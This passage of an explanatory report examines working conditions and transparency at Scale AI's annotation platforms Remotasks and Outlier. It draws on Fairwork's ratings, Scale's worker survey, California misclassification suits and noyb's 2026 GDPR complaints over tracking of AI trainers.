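|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2 out of 10 | Limiting overwork and insecure work; a fair process for disciplinary decisions | 613 |
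| 2023 | 1 out of 10 | Limiting overwork and insecure work | 752 |
| 2025 | 2 out of 10 | Limiting overwork and insecure work; reducing health and safety risks | 776 |

Fairwork revised its criteria in 2024, so the last two scores are not strictly comparable. The 2025 table also leaves out Outlier.

To earn one of Fairwork's ten points, the second for fair contracts, a platform must encourage its clients to tell workers how their work will be used. Fairwork wants to keep workers from unknowingly contributing to something they object to, such as autonomous weapons.

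Remotasks has never earned this second point for contracts, but that alone does not show that it withheld information from workers. A platform cannot earn the second point without the first, which is for clear terms and conditions, and Remotasks has never earned the first either. The 2022 report has better evidence, because Fairwork looked into the question separately and could not verify that Remotasks workers learned the purpose of their tasks.

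Six of the 16 platforms in the 2025 ratings earned the point for passing this information on, including Elharefa, an Egyptian freelance site that now requires clients to state a project's intended purpose. Most of the six sell translation, freelance services or access to survey participants, and their clients probably have less to hide than a company developing a new AI model.

Before the 2025 ratings, Remotasks made 11 changes, more than any other platform except Elharefa. For example, it began to pay for time spent loading and reading a task, and it promised 30 days' notice of contract changes. None of the changes gives workers the name of a client or the purpose of a project. Remotasks also now states in its guidelines that declining work will not affect a worker's ratings. That change could help workers who are uneasy about an unexplained task, but only if they know enough about the task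 to want to decline it.

Scale objected to its 2025 score, and Fairwork printed the objection in full. The company called the evaluation "overly subjective in key areas" and said the score did not reflect all its improvements, which included an anonymous hotline and clearer explanations when it closes an account. Scale did not mention telling workers who the clients are or what the work is for.

### Fairwork's argument about hidden work

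The two-page profile of Remotasks in Fairwork's 2022 report describes Scale and Remotasks as "two platforms in one". Most platforms bring clients and workers together on one website, but Scale dealt only with clients and Remotasks only with workers. Fairwork found that they "do not clearly publicise their link", but confirmed that projects sold by Scale went to Remotasks workers in over 90 countries. Mark Graham, the Oxford researcher who later spoke to Inc., helped write the report.

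Fairwork's report calls one result of this arrangement "obfuscation". The word refers mainly to clients and users of the finished AI products, who could not see the work or the workers, rather than to workers who had never heard of Scale. A carmaker that buys labelled video from Scale may know nothing about what the labellers earn, so it has no reason to ask for better conditions.

Fairwork then explains why this could leave workers open to exploitation. Labour inspectors in a worker's own country may not notice a foreign website. The terms of use also made workers agree that they were independent contractors, who usually have no right to a minimum wage or to sick pay. And when a single company manages the work so closely, workers may find it hard to contact one another except through that company. (Remotasks did have forums, but it ran them itself.)

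The argument is plausible, but Fairwork did not test it by comparing split platforms with ordinary ones. Its table suggests that poor conditions can exist without a split. Amazon Mechanical Turk, where clients and workers use the same website, scored zero in 2022, two points below Remotasks. Separation may still make bad treatment harder to see or challenge.

The report also records Scale's defence, unrelated to confidentiality, that a website just for workers could make things clearer for them and for the company. This is a reasonable case for having two websites, since annotators have no use for a sales page aimed at carmakers, but it does not explain why the workers' site left out the owner's name.

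Scale's public client list at the time included the US Army, the US Air Force, the drone maker Skydio and PayPal. Remotasks workers needed a PayPal account to receive their pay, so a worker could have unknowingly labelled data for the company that handled their wages. However, Fairwork had no evidence of what PayPal bought or who worked on it.

### Scale's survey of its workers

Scale AI reported much more favourable figures in its September 2023 statement, from an anonymous survey of more than 5,000 Remotasks workers around the world. Nearly 75% rated their satisfaction with Remotasks at 4 or 5 out of 5, and over 80% gave its flexibility the same ratings.

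The statement omits how Scale chose the 5,000 workers, how many people ignored the survey, and whether it asked anyone whose account was closed. A random sample of that size would be accurate to within about one percentage point, but a survey that reaches only active workers misses many of the people with the strongest complaints. Even by the published figures, more than 1,200 of the workers surveyed rated their satisfaction at 3 or lower.

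The published results do not show whether workers knew that Scale owned Remotasks or who its clients were. A worker could enjoy choosing their own hours without knowing either, and Joe, the trainer in Nairobi, might well have given Remotasks a 4 before he had heard of Scale.

Fairwork does not appear to have published a figure for this either. Its 2025 survey did find that 40% of respondents across all 16 platforms did not know they could appeal against a platform's decisions. Some respondents on other annotation sites said they did not know what their work was for, including a Brazilian on Mechanical Turk who recorded gestures for a webcam and was unsure whether anyone would use them to train an AI system. Scale also commissioned a report from the consultancy Oxford Economics in 2025, but it calls for the same caution as a company's own survey because Scale chose the researcher.

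The two sets of evidence also differ widely on pay. Scale said its economists reviewed pay every quarter to keep it fair, considering local rent, healthcare and transport, and that it worked with the Global Living Wage Coalition. Two months earlier, Fairwork had found no evidence of a minimum wage policy at Remotasks or at the four similar platforms it rated. The 250 workers it surveyed across the five platforms earned an average of $2.15 an hour, and more than a quarter of their hours were unpaid.

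These findings do not directly contradict each other. An average over five platforms and 51 countries is weak evidence about Remotasks in any one place, and $2.15 buys more in Nairobi than in London. But reviewing pay does not guarantee a minimum, and by 2025 Fairwork still had not seen enough evidence to give Remotasks the point for guaranteeing one.

### The California suits

In December 2024, workers in California began to sue Scale together with its platforms, alleging that the companies had misclassified them as independent contractors when they were legally employees. California gives employees, but not contractors, a right to a minimum wage, overtime pay and rest breaks.

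The litigation led to a $12.5 million settlement. This does not establish that Scale misclassified anyone, because a settlement ends a dispute without a ruling on whether the allegations were true. A judge has to approve a settlement that covers a whole class of workers, but the judge considers whether the terms are fair to those workers, not whether the company broke the law.

To win a case like this, workers need to show who hired them and what that company does. California law presumes that a worker is an employee unless the hiring company proves that it does not control how the person works, that the work is outside its usual business, and that the person runs an independent business of the same kind. The law exempts some freelance writers, editors and translators, and a platform like Outlier might try to use that exemption.

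Who owns the platform matters for the second requirement. If a worker sues only Remotasks, the company's lawyers might argue that its business is running a website where people find small jobs, and that annotation is the workers' business. Uber has tried a similar argument about driving, without much success in California's courts. Scale would find this harder to argue because it sells annotated data. Ownership can also help to show control if the parent company sets the pay, writes the rules and assigns the tasks.

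In California, workers can sue before they know who owns a platform, using placeholder names for unidentified defendants and adding the real names later. Once a case has begun, their lawyers can demand company records. But a worker first has to find a lawyer willing to take the case, which is easier if the worker can name a company worth billions rather than just a website. Wage claims also have deadlines, which can pass while a worker is still finding out whom to sue.

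Being a contractor can make it harder to identify the employer. In California, an employee's payslip must show the employer's legal name and address, but contractors do not get payslips. American contractors who earn enough receive a tax form that names whoever paid them, though this may be a subsidiary. A worker who has seen the names Scale, Outlier, Remotasks and Smart Ecosystem can avoid guessing which one is the employer by suing the parent company along with its platforms.

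California's wage laws mainly protect people who work in the state. Joe and Victor in Nairobi could not have used them even after Dzieza told them about Scale. They would have had to rely on Kenyan law against a company based in San Francisco.

### The complaints in Europe

On 27 October 2026, noyb filed five complaints against Scale under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. It filed two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. noyb says that Scale operates Outlier. It accuses the company of collecting huge amounts of personal data and of making workers go through biometric checks, which identify people by physical features such as the face, before they can earn money.

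The complaints grew out of a research project that included legal action from the start. Le Bonniec and Casilli's *AI Workers’ rights litigation* describes interviews with AI trainers in 12 EU countries, a technical study of the data a platform collects, and then lawsuits or complaints. The researchers also gathered more than 50 internal training documents and several workers' complaints from California. Their abstract does not name the platform, but the project's partners, DiPLab, Reversing.Works and the French legal group Intérêt à Agir, also worked with noyb on the Outlier complaints.

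Researchers who plan to bring a case have a reason to look for evidence that supports it. Thomas Le Bonniec of DiPLab says in noyb's announcement that this kind of surveillance "only thrives because of its deliberate lack of transparency". The interviews and technical tests may show that workers lacked information, but they cannot easily show that anyone withheld it deliberately. The technical findings are easier to check than the interviews because another engineer can record what data a web page sends and where it goes.

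According to Carrer, the researchers identified 16 tracking tools on Outlier that recorded biometric data, social media activity and behaviour on the platform. They say the tools sent data to other companies, including social networks and the AI developers Anthropic, OpenAI and GroqCloud, without workers being properly informed or giving valid consent. Rijo (2026) reports in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* noyb's allegation that tracking pixels from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook were running while people worked. A pixel is a small piece of code that notifies an advertising company when someone visits a page.

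A company that receives such data is not necessarily the client for a worker's task. OpenAI, for instance, may only supply software that Outlier uses. But if the allegation about Facebook's pixel is correct, Meta could have received data about people working on its projects who knew those projects only by a code name.

The GDPR puts most duties on the "controller", the company that decides why and how to collect personal data. The controller must tell people who it is when it collects their data. Outlier's older privacy policy named Smart Ecosystem, not Scale. If Scale was already making those decisions then, regulators could find that the policy named the wrong company, or only one of two jointly responsible companies. According to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026), none of the four countries' regulators had made any finding against Scale by 3 November.

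European workers may also be able to use the GDPR to identify clients. Anyone in the EU can ask a company that controls their personal data for a copy, and the company normally has a month to reply. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that people who ask are generally entitled to know exactly who received their data, not just a category such as "business partners". A worker whose details Scale passed to a client could therefore ask which client it was, though Scale might reply that the answer would reveal a trade secret. The law would not help workers whose clients received only the finished labels.

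One aim of Le Bonniec and Casilli's project is to reach the clients in another way, by holding companies responsible for using AI services whose training breaks EU law. They also want trade unions to use data protection law on behalf of platform workers. This may suit workers who can't afford to prove they are employees, because the GDPR also protects contractors.

Scale rejected the allegations on 28 October, according to Popular AI, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. Under the GDPR, that may not be enough. Consent has to be informed and freely given, and regulators doubt that it is free when people would lose paid work by refusing. A company can sometimes process data without consent, for example when it needs the data to carry out a contract. This might justify checking a worker's identity, but would be harder to argue for an advertising pixel.

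Rijo notes that Scale has no base in the EU. The GDPR still applies to foreign companies that monitor people's behaviour there, but a company without an EU base cannot deal with a single lead regulator, as firms with a European headquarters usually can. The authorities in all four countries can therefore investigate Scale separately and may reach different conclusions about whether it told Outlier's workers enough.
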